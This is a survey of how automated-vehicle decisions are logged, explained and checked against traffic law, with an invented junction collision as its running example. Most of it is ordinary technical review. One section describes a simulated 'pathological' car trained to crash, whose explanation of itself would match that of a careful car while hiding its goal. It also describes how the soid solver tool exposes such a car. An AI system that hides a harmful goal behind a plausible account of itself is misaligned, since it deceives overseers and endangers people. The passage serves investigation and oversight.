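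The standard doesn't set a level that products must reach, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it. But a regulator could use it quite easily by requiring driverless cars to meet one of the upper levels for investigators.

### Events without reasons

The table compares these rules with the fields of a full decision record. It omits the software version, because UN Regulation No. 156 already deals with identifying vehicle software.

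| Rule | Time | Percepts | Beliefs and goals | Plans, guards and choice | Action and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Yes | Images, sensor data and detected objects around a trigger | No | No | Movement around a trigger, and any fallback |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted | Yes | Messages from a remote operator | No | No | Listed events, such as emergency manoeuvres |
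| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Left to regulations |
| EU AI Act (most cars exempt) | In effect, through event logs | Only for remote biometric identification | No | No, but some people can request an explanation | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| IEEE 7001, upper levels (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | As part of the reasons | Reasons for high-level decisions | Yes |

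None of the binding rules requires a car to store the reasons for its decisions. An older regulation, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane-keeping, does require a DSSAD that records the "reason" for certain events, for example that the car asked its driver to take over because of a system failure. These labels are useful, but they come from a short list of causes and wouldn't explain why a car chose to enter a junction.

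Governments have begun to discuss the problem for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the driving decision. In October 2026 Japan told the UN drafting group that the root cause of an accident is difficult to find in such systems because they offer limited visibility into their decisions and their behaviour is hard to reproduce. It proposed identifying the issues and then discussing possible requirements before amending the rules.

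A BDI agent could easily meet a rule that required every car to store its beliefs and rejected plans, but an end-to-end model might not be able to, because it may have no such items to store. The UN regulation is meant to be neutral between technologies, so regulators would find such a rule hard to accept. They could instead require every manufacturer to show, for a sample of recorded decisions, which information changed the outcome. A manufacturer with a readable agent could do that from its log, but others would have to develop a method and prove that it works.

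## Answering why the agent acted as it did

Explaining a decision, even with a complete log, requires finding the few entries that matter. The invented car could write thousands of entries on a short trip, but its decision to enter the junction depended on about five of them. Algorithms can find those entries and turn them into an answer.

The approach began as a way to debug software. Ko and Myers built Whyline, a tool that lets programmers point at something a program did and ask why it happened, or why something else didn't. In *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, Winikoff (2017) reports that Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight for people programming in Alice, a teaching language. Novice Java programmers with Whyline were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it. In *Debugging is explaining*, Hindriks (2012) proposed asking agent programs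 the same questions, since an agent chooses its actions based on its beliefs and goals.

### From an action back to a percept

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, built such a tool for Gwendolen, aimed at the people who use a robot and not just its programmers. They started with the recorder that Koeman and colleagues had designed for GOAL and added events it lacked, such as selecting a plan or creating an intention. For each type of event, a rule finds the cause earlier in the trace:

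- The agent took an action because it had selected a plan containing that action.
- It selected the plan because the guard held and a new goal or belief had triggered the plan.
- It held a belief because it had perceived something, because a plan added the belief, or because it started with it.
- It had a goal because a plan adopted the goal, or because it started with it.

With the notation simplified, the rule for actions is:

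why(*action*, *k*, *N*) = select(*plan*, *k*, *M*) because why(select(*plan*, *k*, *M*))

The agent took the action at step *N* as part of intention number *k*. *M* is the latest step before *N* at which the agent selected a plan for intention *k* that contains the action. An agent may work on several intentions in turn, so if two of them led to braking, a search that ignored *k* could find the wrong plan.

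Applied to the log of the invented collision, the rules give this chain:

1. The car did `enter` at 12.2 because it had selected plan 4, which contains `enter`.
2. It selected plan 4 because it had the goal `across` and believed `at_line`, `looked` and `way_clear`.
3. It believed `way_clear` because it had received that percept.

The other branches are just as short. Perception supplied `at_line`, plan 2 added `looked`, and the car started with the goal `across`.

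Koeman and colleagues' rules do not explain percepts, so the chain of explanation stops just before the most important fact, that the abstraction engine discarded the camera detection. An investigator would need one more rule, linking each percept to the sensor readings and the threshold that produced it. Engineers could easily write this rule for the abstraction engine, but not for the neural network that gave the detection its low confidence.

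The tool normally shows the chain only as far as the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention, and the user can click on a belief to see where it came from. It also leaves out the success of earlier steps in the plan, which Koeman and colleagues think most users wouldn't count as a reason. A "predicate dictionary", written separately for each application, turns the program's terms into English.

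The tool was tried on an agent that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on the wind and the acceptable risk. The agent's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert operators, but this is weak evidence because no operators took part.

### Goal trees and three cups of coffee

A backward trace shows that an option was available, but not why the agent preferred it to another available option. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues add preferences to the explanation. They follow the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their actions by citing beliefs, desires and "valuings", meaning what they like or dislike about an action or its result.

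The method uses a goal tree. Each leaf is an action, with conditions that must hold before it and conditions that hold after it. Every other node is a goal with branches below it. To achieve an AND goal, the agent must complete all the branches, sometimes in a fixed order. To achieve an OR goal, it picks one branch, and each branch has a condition for when the agent may pick it.

In one example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from three places. The kitchen has bad free coffee but requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann's office has decent free coffee, but only when Ann is there. The shop has the best coffee but charges for it.

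To answer "why did you do X?", the method collects three kinds of explanatory factor:

- **Desires:** the goals above X in the tree. It omits OR goals, because "I wanted kitchen coffee" is more informative than "I wanted coffee".
- **Beliefs:** the conditions that made X and the chosen branches possible, and the false conditions that ruled out other branches.
- **Preferences:** for each branch that was available but not chosen, the fact that the agent preferred the one it took.

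In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff extends the method to questions like "why did you do X instead of F?", where F is the foil. People often mean this kind of question even when they leave the second half unsaid. The extended method drops any goal that lies above both X and F, since that goal can't explain the difference. But it still uses the closest goal they share when collecting preferences and ruled-out branches, because the agent chose between X and F there. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, assuming that the person asking found nothing odd until X.

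Suppose the agent fetched its own card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. A colleague's card was also available, the agent had money, and Ann was out. The table gives the full explanation of why the agent fetched its own card, then of why it did so rather than fetch the colleague's.

| Factor | Reason for including it in full | Kept in the contrast? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | It is the goal that the card served | No |
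| Belief: I have my own card | It made this action possible | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | It made the kitchen an option | No |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | It ruled out the office | No |
| Preference: my card over a colleague's | Both cards were available | Yes |
| Preference: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | The shop was available too | No |

The contrast reduces six factors to two. If someone asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, however, the same rules keep all six, including the preference between the two cards, which has nothing to do with the shop. This happens because the filter depends on where the two actions separate in the tree, and these two separate at the top.

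Explaining why an agent took one action rather than another usually takes fewer factors than explaining the action in full. Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees and compared full and contrastive explanations for their actions. When the full explanation had more than ten factors, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length, however long the full one was.

The method can also explain a change of plan. If Ann leaves before the agent reaches her office, its reasons for going to the shop include having tried and failed to get coffee from her.

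An explanation should mention preferences only if the program used them. In the invented junction program, only one guard can hold at a time, so the car never has to choose between available plans. It would be false to say that the car "preferred" entering to waiting, even though that might sound natural.

### Why the car entered instead of waiting

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, answer contrastive questions about AgentSpeak programs using only the plans and the log, so nobody has to draw a goal tree first. Their method also works for the invented collision, with `enter` as the fact and `wait` as the foil:

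1. Find the plan behind the actual event. The log shows that `enter` came from plan 4.
2. Find a plan that contains the foil. Only plan 3 contains `wait`. If there were several, the method would pick the one whose conditions most resembled those of plan 4.
3. List the conditions that the foil's plan needs and the actual plan doesn't.
4. For each of these, find the last event that made it false before the agent chose.

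Both plans need the goal `across` and the beliefs `at_line` and `looked`. Plan 3 also needs the agent not to believe `way_clear`, so step 3 gives:

{`across`, `at_line`, `looked`, `~way_clear`} − {`across`, `at_line`, `looked`, `way_clear`} = {`~way_clear`}

The last event that made `~way_clear` false was the agent adding `way_clear` at 12.1. The car entered instead of waiting because, a tenth of a second earlier, it had come to believe that the way was clear. This gives an investigator a much better starting point than the full log, but they still have to find out where the belief came from.

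The method doesn't work for every foil. It can't explain why the car didn't swerve, because no plan contains a swerve and so there is nothing to compare. It also fails when the simulated taxi passes over its plan for harsh conditions only because another plan comes first in the file. The method looks for an event that blocked the plan, and in this case there isn't one.

### Why not, and why can't you?

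Winikoff discusses the problem of file order in an earlier method for AgentSpeak. When a programmer asks why the agent didn't take some action, the method looks for a plan that contains it and answers that the plan's guard was false, that the plan started but failed before reaching the action, or that an earlier plan succeeded and the agent never got to this one. If the agent did take the action, the method reports that instead.

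Winikoff tried the method on an agent that delivers coloured blocks. While holding one blue block, the agent went to another and tried to pick that up too. The programmer asked why, and learned that the guard required the agent not to be holding the second block. This condition had been true since the start of the run, which seemed odd because it should have changed whenever the agent picked up a block. After four questions, the programmer found the mistake, which was that the guard should have required the agent not to be holding *any* block.

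Missing beliefs are harder to explain. Either something removed the belief or an event that would have added it never happened, and there may be many such events. In the collision, someone might ask why the car didn't believe `hazard` at 14.2. None of the six plans adds that belief, so the investigator has to look at perception, the only other possible source.

If the log doesn't include the rejected plans, investigators have to run the agent's reasoning again. They load the exact version the car was using, restore the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions from just before the decision, and let it choose a plan. They should first do this without changing anything. If the agent doesn't pick plan 4 again, they may have the wrong version or an incomplete log, or the programming language may allow more than one choice, as GOAL does. Once they get the same choice, they can inspect every guard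 missing from the log.

A rerun like this is reliable for one decision only. If the car had waited at 12.2, the cyclist might have passed in front of it, and the car's sensors would never have registered the impact that the log records. To find out what would have happened next, investigators need a simulation of the road. Winikoff's contrastive method has a similar problem. Ideally a foil would be something the agent could have done, but checking this would mean exploring other possible runs, so the method uses a quicker test based on the two actions' positions in the tree.

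Someone who asks an agent "Why can't you?" wants to know what keeps preventing an action. Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026), in *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, offer a method that could answer this, though they didn't design it for BDI agents. In one of their examples, a wind turbine doesn't follow a command from its wind park. They model what the park expects and what the turbine does, and write conditions such as wind speed as separate assumptions. A solver then checks whether the two models can end in the same state. If they can't, the algorithm finds the conflicting assumptions, removes the one with the highest weight and checks again, repeating this until the models can end in the same state. It then gives the removed assumptions as the explanation.

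Suppose the invented car sits at an empty junction and doesn't move. Engineers could give the solver the car's plans, the abstraction engine's rules and the current readings. If removing the assumption that the latest camera image was more than 0.2 seconds old would let the car enter, they would know that slow images were stopping it. There may be several such explanations, but the algorithm returns only one.

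*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) explains the decisions of robots that use behaviour trees, another way to organise decisions, by pairing each reason with at least one change that would have ruled it out and produced the foil. For the collision, the reason would be that the car believed `way_clear`, and the change would be removing that belief, which would have made the car wait. Checking such claims across many possible beliefs requires symbolic execution, which is more useful for judging whether the decision was lawful.

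### When explanations helped

The early studies asked people which explanations they liked. Winikoff and colleagues showed 109 people recruited online a version of the coffee story and had them rank five explanations of what the agent did. The two ranked highest were one that combined preferences with beliefs and one that gave a concrete preference, such as that this coffee was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. A vague claim to have chosen the best possible coffee usually came last. In a second survey, about a software assistant, people again favoured explanations that included preferences, but didn't favour those that added an account of how one action prepared for another. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko also found evidence that single-factor explanations are too short.

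Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, studied when people want an explanation and what it should contain. They gave 33 students and academics written scenarios about a kitchen robot. In one, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table in the dishwasher, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first because the door is closed and it can't open the door with its hands full. Participants rated how surprised they were, said whether they wanted an explanation, and scored six possible explanations from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

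| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a further, unnecessary action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the study's model used the surprise ratings unchanged, on their scale of 1 to 5, about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all would want an explanation, compared with 89% of those at the middle of the scale. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 120 answers came from only 33 people. The scenarios all involved unexpected actions, so the study provides little evidence about routine ones.

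Wang and colleagues then wrote an algorithm for Jason that keeps a list of which actions people expect to follow which. When the robot is about to perform a pair of actions that isn't on the list, it explains itself and adds the pair. This is sensible in a kitchen, where people don't want to hear the same explanation every time the robot opens the dishwasher. A car shouldn't use the same list to decide what to record, because looking around and then entering a junction is among the most expected things it does and so would go unrecorded.

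*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports the largest of these experiments with a comparison group. Winikoff randomly assigned people to get full explanations, contrastive ones or none, and described three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis used 104 of the 161 responses, leaving out 30 from people who failed attention checks and 27 from people whose answers about trust were inconsistent.

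People who got contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who got full ones, by roughly half a point on a five-point scale (p = 0.009 for the robot and 0.042 for the drone). They were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing in two of the six scenarios. They reported better understanding in only one scenario (p = 0.041), and six tests would produce at least one such result by luck about a quarter of the time. Ratings of explanation quality didn't differ in any scenario.

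Neither kind of explanation made people trust the system more than no explanation did. In two scenarios, people who got a full explanation were significantly less confident in the system than people who got none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off, and notes that Kaptein and colleagues had found people less likely to follow a system's advice when it came with explanations.

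People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation is "I did this because I have a spatula". The foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the method had filtered out the fact that the first side was done. But most people probably weren't wondering why the robot hadn't tossed it. Winikoff recommends letting people name the foil themselves.

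### Trust without understanding

These studies mostly measure whether people like an explanation, and a fluent explanation can win undeserved trust. Winikoff had people rate their own understanding and didn't test it. The robot and the drone also behaved correctly in every scenario, so more trust was always the right response, and the experiment couldn't show whether explanations help people notice a bad decision. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Hase and Bansal that tested whether explanations helped people predict what an agent would do, and found that the explanations people considered good weren't necessarily the helpful ones.

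In two of the drone scenarios the drone has to deliver supplies, but the full explanation, as printed, gives its task as guiding a first responder. People rated the quality of these explanations about the same as that of the contrastive ones, which didn't mention the task. The error may exist only in the paper, but if participants saw it too, it doesn't seem to have lowered their ratings much.

A BDI explanation is partly protected against this problem because the algorithm takes each factor from the program and its log, so a programmer can check whether the agent really used it. A language model's account of its own behaviour has no such guarantee. But the check covers only what the agent believed, and careless wording can present a belief as a fact. Koeman and colleagues' example of a dictionary entry turns `state(X)` into "the robot is in state X". By the same pattern, `way_clear` would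 become "the way was clear", which the injured cyclist disputes. The dictionary should produce "the car believed the way was clear" instead.

Future studies should include wrong decisions and test whether people can spot them. The Whyline experiments came closer to this by measuring how quickly programmers found faults, and the gains were much larger than any in the surveys of BDI explanations.

### Passengers, programmers and investigators

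A passenger in the invented car mainly needs a short answer when the car does something unexpected. If it waits at an apparently empty junction, "I can't see far enough to the left" is a sufficient answer. The studies suggest leaving out the overall goal, since the passenger already knows the car is trying to get across.

A programmer needs details a passenger would find tedious, including the original names of beliefs, the guard of every plan considered, and whether earlier steps succeeded. In the blocks example, the mistake was one variable in a guard, which an English summary could easily have hidden. Yan and colleagues treat explaining an agent to its engineers and explaining it to users as separate purposes.

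Investigators need to be able to check every statement in an explanation against the log and trace it back past the percept. Contrastive explanations may also help them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* cites a study of autonomous driving by Omeiza and colleagues, which found that such explanations didn't significantly improve understanding but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

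They may also have to compare the car's version of events with someone else's. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) presents a dialogue in which a person and an agent gradually reveal what each thinks happened, until they find a difference or conclude that they agree. The cyclist might state that she was in plain view at 12.0, while the car's trace records a belief that the way was clear. Davies and Esfandiari object that such a dialogue can take many questions to reach the point that matters. That would annoy a passenger, but it is a minor drawback in an investigation.

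Investigators should choose the foils themselves. Suppose the manufacturer explains why the car entered instead of looking around again. Plan 2, which contains `look_around`, applies only if the agent doesn't believe `looked`, and the agent had added that belief at 12.1. By Davies and Esfandiari's method, the whole answer is that the car entered because it had already looked. This is true, but it omits the false belief that the way was clear.

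## Judging whether a recorded decision was lawful

A correct explanation of a decision doesn't show that the decision was lawful. The car in the invented collision entered the junction because it believed the way was clear. An investigator can accept that explanation and still conclude that the car broke the law.

### What an investigator has to settle

The judgment depends on four questions, and each needs different evidence.

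1. Did the car's conduct break a rule? The answer depends on what was on the road, so investigators need camera images, measurements and witnesses. The agent's beliefs make no difference here.
2. Were the agent's beliefs true? Investigators compare the beliefs in the log with what was on the road.
3. Was the choice lawful given those beliefs? Investigators compare the chosen plan and its guard with the rule, and ignore what was really on the road.
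4. Should the maker have foreseen the error? The log seldom contains the answer. Test results, reports of near misses and engineers' notes on why they chose a threshold are more useful.

A decision can be bad even when the resulting action is lawful. Suppose a car believes a cyclist is coming and enters a junction anyway, but the "cyclist" is a road sign. The car has broken no rule and hurt nobody, so the case won't reach a court. Its decision was still as bad as if the cyclist had been real, and a regulator who found it in a log should want the program fixed.

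### Offences that depend on reasons

Most traffic offences depend on conduct alone. In Britain, a driver who passes a red light or exceeds the speed limit commits an offence even without meaning to or noticing. An investigator can judge such offences from the car's movements, without examining the agent's program.

Similarly, some civil claims fall under strict liability, where an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. British and EU law on defective products requires proof that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 also makes the insurer pay for harm that an insured car causes while driving itself. The cyclist might therefore receive compensation before anyone has read the log.

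Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, which includes guarding against harm they should have foreseen. A sincere but careless belief is therefore no defence. Intent matters most in serious crimes such as murder.

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reasons for a wrongful act almost always affect how severely the law treats it. The paper quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked".

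Judson and colleagues propose that courts infer a program's intent as they infer a human driver's, from whether the facts fit a purpose, since a court can't replay a driver's thoughts either. This avoids the question of whether a machine can really intend anything. They would hold the program's controller responsible, meaning the company or person behind it. The approach is sensible because it doesn't rely on what programmers named their variables. It leaves open what a court should do when a program acts as if it meant to cause crashes but the company's documents show that nobody wanted that.

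The law is also unsettled. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), one of the few comparative studies, finds that American rules on autonomous vehicles differ and can't cover every problem the vehicles raise.

### Checking a log against the rules

Checking a trace is much easier than model checking because there is only one run to examine. For a formula that begins with "always", a program goes through the entries in order and reports any that make the rest of the formula false. Two versions of the ban on entering without a gap apply to the invented collision:

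□ (*enter* → *gap*)

□ (*enter* → B *way_clear*)

The car issued the command `enter` at 12.2 seconds, when it believed `way_clear`, so the second formula holds. To test the first, the investigator needs the cyclist's position. The camera recorded her 22 metres away at 12.0 seconds, travelling at 5 metres per second, so by 12.2 she was 21 metres and 4.2 seconds away. If a safe gap is at least five seconds, the first formula is false. The two formulas then give different results because the agent's belief was wrong.

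Signal temporal logic can also give the size of the breach. Here the margin is 4.2 − 5 = −0.8 seconds. This is more useful than only reporting a violation, because a margin of −4 seconds would suggest a much worse failure.

A checker cannot prove from a log that a car broke a rule requiring it to do something "eventually", because the car might have done it after the log ended. The exception is a rule with a deadline.

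A breach can also occur between two log entries. A car travelling at 10 metres per second whose position is logged twice a second moves 5 metres between entries, so it could pass very close to a pedestrian without any entry showing it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes a script for checking the logs of Autoware, an open-source driving system. To test whether the car reached a target area, the script joins consecutive recorded positions with straight lines and checks whether any line crosses the area. This works well over short intervals, but less well if the car swerved between entries.

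Violating a formula that encodes a law isn't always an offence. Manas and colleagues describe early work that used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, to treat laws as duties that a driver may sometimes be justified in breaking. A checker can report that a car crossed a solid line, but someone still has to decide whether avoiding an obstacle justified crossing it.

### Thresholds taken from human drivers

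In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that checks a vehicle's behaviour as it drives. They wrote each rule as a trigger, which determines whether the rule applies at that moment, and a judgment, which determines whether the vehicle is obeying it.

One Chinese traffic rule forbids turning vehicles from interfering with vehicles going straight ahead. When a left-turning vehicle overlaps the oncoming lane, the monitor calculates when each vehicle will reach the point where their paths cross. It reports a violation if the two times differ by 3.4 seconds or less.

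Yu and colleagues derived the 3.4-second threshold from recordings of four Chinese intersections. They examined 341 cases in which the turning vehicle went first, and looked for signs that it had endangered the oncoming vehicle or made it brake noticeably. No threshold perfectly separated the good turns from the bad ones. At 3.4 seconds, the monitor wrongly flagged 9 turns and missed 42 bad ones, an error rate of about 15%.

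The monitor's designers deliberately accepted more misses than false alarms because they built it for enforcement, where a false alarm could mean an undeserved penalty. A car that passes the monitor may therefore still have driven unlawfully. This is a bigger problem for an accident investigator, because a missed violation could end an inquiry too early.

Yu and colleagues then ran the monitor on recordings of human drivers:

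| Rule | Vehicles checked | Share in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way when turning left | 5,467 | 1.85% |
| Not running a red light | 12,994 | 4.19% |
| Motorway speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95.06% |
| Motorway following distance | 18,261 | 84.46% |

The motorway figures are so high because the roads were congested. One flagged vehicle was travelling at 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum speed of 100 km/h, and was less than 20 metres behind the vehicle in front when the rule required 50. The monitor applied its formulas correctly, but they had no exception for traffic jams. An investigator who relied on the results alone would conclude that almost everyone was breaking the law.

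The researchers also ran the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle at a test site, where it detected all three violations they staged: following too closely, cutting in and driving along a lane line. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds. The test shows that the monitor can run in a real vehicle, but three violations are far too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

### Twenty automated vehicles in one competition

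In 2026, Jian and colleagues tested more vehicles, using a monitor to assess 20 automated driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. A language model had derived the monitor's requirements from traffic law, whereas Yu and colleagues had written their formulas by hand.

The test vehicles drove on real roads among virtual traffic. The organisers designed 15 urban scenarios around situations in which human drivers often break the law. The virtual vehicles moved when a test vehicle triggered them. The monitor was installed in each test vehicle's boot, where it received the paths of the vehicle and the surrounding traffic and checked them against the requirements for that scene.

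More than half of the 20 systems failed to yield properly to road users with priority, including emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals, and pedestrians on marked crossings. Seventeen made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double yellow lines, changing lanes across a solid white line, or straddling a dashed line for too long.

These alarming results don't show how often automated vehicles break the law in ordinary driving. The percentages are shares of systems that committed a violation, not violations per kilometre, and the scenarios were designed to provoke violations. The systems also came from research institutions, so the results may not apply to commercial robotaxis. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings, but Jian and colleagues don't report how many violations the monitor missed.

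They suggest that many of the systems treat other road users as physical objects and don't represent who has priority. This is plausible, but the monitor can't confirm it because it checks only how vehicles move. A system that failed to yield might have represented the other vehicle's priority but misestimated its speed. An investigator has to examine the program to find out.

### Questioning the program with a solver

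Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid for this purpose. It lets an investigator question a decision program somewhat as a lawyer cross-examines a witness, and the answers follow logically from the code.

The tool relies on symbolic execution, which means running a program with symbols in place of some of its inputs. Consider a tiny program that enters a junction if the gap *g* is at least five seconds, and otherwise waits. An ordinary run with a gap of 4.4 seconds shows only that the car waits. Symbolic execution follows both branches and records the condition for each:

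(*g* ≥ 5 ∧ *enter*) ∨ (*g* < 5 ∧ *wait*)

This formula covers every decision the program can make. A solver is a program that finds values that make a formula true, or proves that there are none. If an investigator asks whether the car might enter with a gap between four and six seconds, the solver finds an example, such as 5.2 seconds. If the investigator asks whether it would enter with every gap in that range, the solver finds a counterexample, such as 4.5 seconds.

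An investigation with soid goes like this:

1. The investigator finds the critical moment in the log and lists the program's inputs at that moment.
2. For a factual query, the investigator leaves the inputs as they were. For a counterfactual query, the investigator changes some of them or replaces a value with a range.
3. The investigator names a decision, such as "the car does not move".
4. soid turns the relevant parts of the code into a formula and passes it to a solver called Z3.
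5. The solver returns yes or no, with an example or counterexample where there is one, and the investigator decides what to ask next.

In symbols, a "would" query tests whether this formula is true for every possible set of values:

(φ ∧ ¬*F* ∧ Π) → β

Here φ describes the changed inputs, *F* the actual inputs, Π the paths through the program, and β the decision. The term ¬*F* prevents the real event from serving as the answer to a hypothetical question. A "might" query needs only one set of values for which φ, ¬*F*, Π and β are all true.

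soid keeps the outside world fixed after the critical moment. Its answers therefore concern what the program would have decided, not whether the crash would still have happened.

### Three cars that crashed in the same way

Judson and colleagues tried soid on a simulated crash at an intersection. A self-driving car detected that another car was signalling a right turn and moved into the intersection without the right of way. The other car went straight on, and they collided. The self-driving car was at fault, but the reason for its decision could affect how severely a court treated the company behind it.

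Three versions of the car had the same basic code but were trained differently, and all three caused the same collision. The "standard" version received a heavy penalty for crashes and a reward for speed. The "impatient" version received a reward only for speed. The "pathological" version received a large reward for crashing.

The table shows soid's answers, with the average time over ten runs.

| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological |
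|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes (4.2 s) | Yes (4.2 s) | Yes (4.2 s) |
| Might it have stayed still if the other car's turn signal had been different? | Yes (7.8 s) | No (7.7 s) | No (7.7 s) |
| Might it have stayed still if the signal and the other car's position had been different? | Yes (195 s) | No (139 s) | Yes (280 s) |

The first query rules out explanations such as a brake failure. The second shows that only the standard car took the signal into account. The third distinguishes the impatient car from the pathological one, because the impatient car would have moved in every case the query covers, while the pathological car would sometimes have waited.

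The standard car would also have waited in some cases, so an investigator would want to know when the pathological car waits. Judson and colleagues suggest asking whether it would have waited if it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling. A careful car would have no reason to wait then, but a car trained to crash might wait to lure the other car in front of it. The researchers expect a "yes" only from the pathological car, but they give no running times for this query.

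An ordinary explanation wouldn't have revealed the difference between the standard and pathological cars. Judson and colleagues point out that both could truthfully give the same explanation, that going straight probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring them closer to their goal, even though the pathological car's goal included crashing.

The experiment was easier than a real investigation because the researchers had trained the cars and knew which differences to look for. An investigator who did not think to ask about the turn signal would have missed those differences.

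### What soid needs

soid needs the program that was running at the time and a log that nobody has altered. A dishonest manufacturer could hand over a cleaner version of the code, and the solver would then give correct answers about the wrong program. Hashes of the software help to prevent this. The program must also be deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same decision, and the investigator has to know what its inputs and outputs mean.

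Time is another limit. Letting the other car's position vary raised the number of possible paths through the program from 3 to 19, and the query time from under eight seconds to between two and five minutes. Queries that let several values vary could take far longer. The cars used fairly small learned models in a simple simulator, and soid did not yet support the deep neural networks that driverless cars commonly use for perception. Investigators could more realistically apply this method to the code that handles a network's output.

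That code is often worth examining. In another example, Judson and colleagues used a program that estimates a person's health risk from measurements including body mass index. The program is written for kilograms and metres but receives pounds and inches. For someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall, it calculates an index of 0.05 instead of about 36. The part that classifies people is correct, so examining it alone would not reveal the error. soid analysed the whole program and confirmed in four seconds that a different weight would have changed the result from low risk to high.

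The invented car has a similar weakness in its abstraction engine, which discarded the cyclist because the camera's confidence was 0.41 and the minimum was 0.60. An investigator could ask two questions about this:

- If the confidence had been 0.60 or higher, would the car have waited? Yes, in every case. The engine would have accepted a cyclist 4.4 seconds away and withheld `way_clear`.
- With a confidence of 0.41, might the car have waited if she had been closer? No. The engine would have discarded her even at 2 metres.

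The second answer is worse for the manufacturer, because it shows that the engine treats a doubtful detection right in front of the car the same as one far down the road. Anyone could work this out by hand for such a small program, but doing so for a real car's code would require a tool.

### Combining witnesses with robot data

Investigators also need evidence from people. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes the RoboTIPS project's plan to stage three accidents, involving a robot for assisted living, a toy robot and an autonomous vehicle. Volunteers would play the victims, witnesses and investigators. The project later ran an exercise with a warehouse exoskeleton rather than a car, so that exercise provides only indirect evidence about investigating driving decisions.

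For that exercise, Winfield and colleagues told the volunteer playing the victim, Paul, what would happen. Everyone else knew only their own role, so the witnesses came across the accident unprepared and had no scripted lines. The two investigators arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed six people and then examined the exoskeleton's log.

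The investigators learned from the interviews that there had been an earlier accident, in which Paul's co-worker Mike fell during their scuffle before the box fell on Paul. Mike accused Paul of using the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denied. Because the muscle readings were missing, the investigators couldn't determine with any confidence who was right.

They were much more confident about the second accident. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. His manager thought Paul had been upset after the scuffle and had made a wrong movement. The log's sudden drop to zero supported Paul's account, and a faulty recorder alone would not explain the stiffness that both Paul and the paramedic described.

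The log also couldn't show that Paul had ignored advice to take a break, or that he had started again without waiting for a supervisor. The investigators learned this from witnesses, and it affected their conclusions about who was responsible and how to prevent another accident. Two of their four recommendations concerned working practices. The other two were a fail-safe to stop a power cut from freezing the exoskeleton under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

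The investigation took a single day, whereas a real one could last months, but its order is still worth copying. In the invented collision, investigators should interview the cyclist before showing her the car's log, because people can unintentionally adjust their memories to fit a record that looks precise.

### The invented collision: three versions and a verdict

The log of the invented collision shows a false percept, but two other faults could have led to the same impact. In all three versions the junction has broken white lines, so under Rule 172 of the Highway Code a driver must give way to traffic on the main road. The cyclist is on the main road, 22 metres away at 12.0. Perception reports a `hazard` only when something is directly in front of the car, so the car doesn't brake for her in any version.

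| | False percept | Faulty plan | Wrongly formalised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car break the rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Were its beliefs true? | No | Yes | Only by the program's definition |
| Was the choice lawful given those beliefs? | Yes | No | Yes, if "clear" meant what the law requires |
| Should the maker have foreseen the error? | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding entry | 3: the engine discards the cyclist | 5: the car enters without believing `way_clear` | 3: the engine accepts the cyclist but sends `way_clear` |

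The car's entry was unlawful in every version because it failed to give way. Its beliefs don't change that, but they help show who made the mistake.

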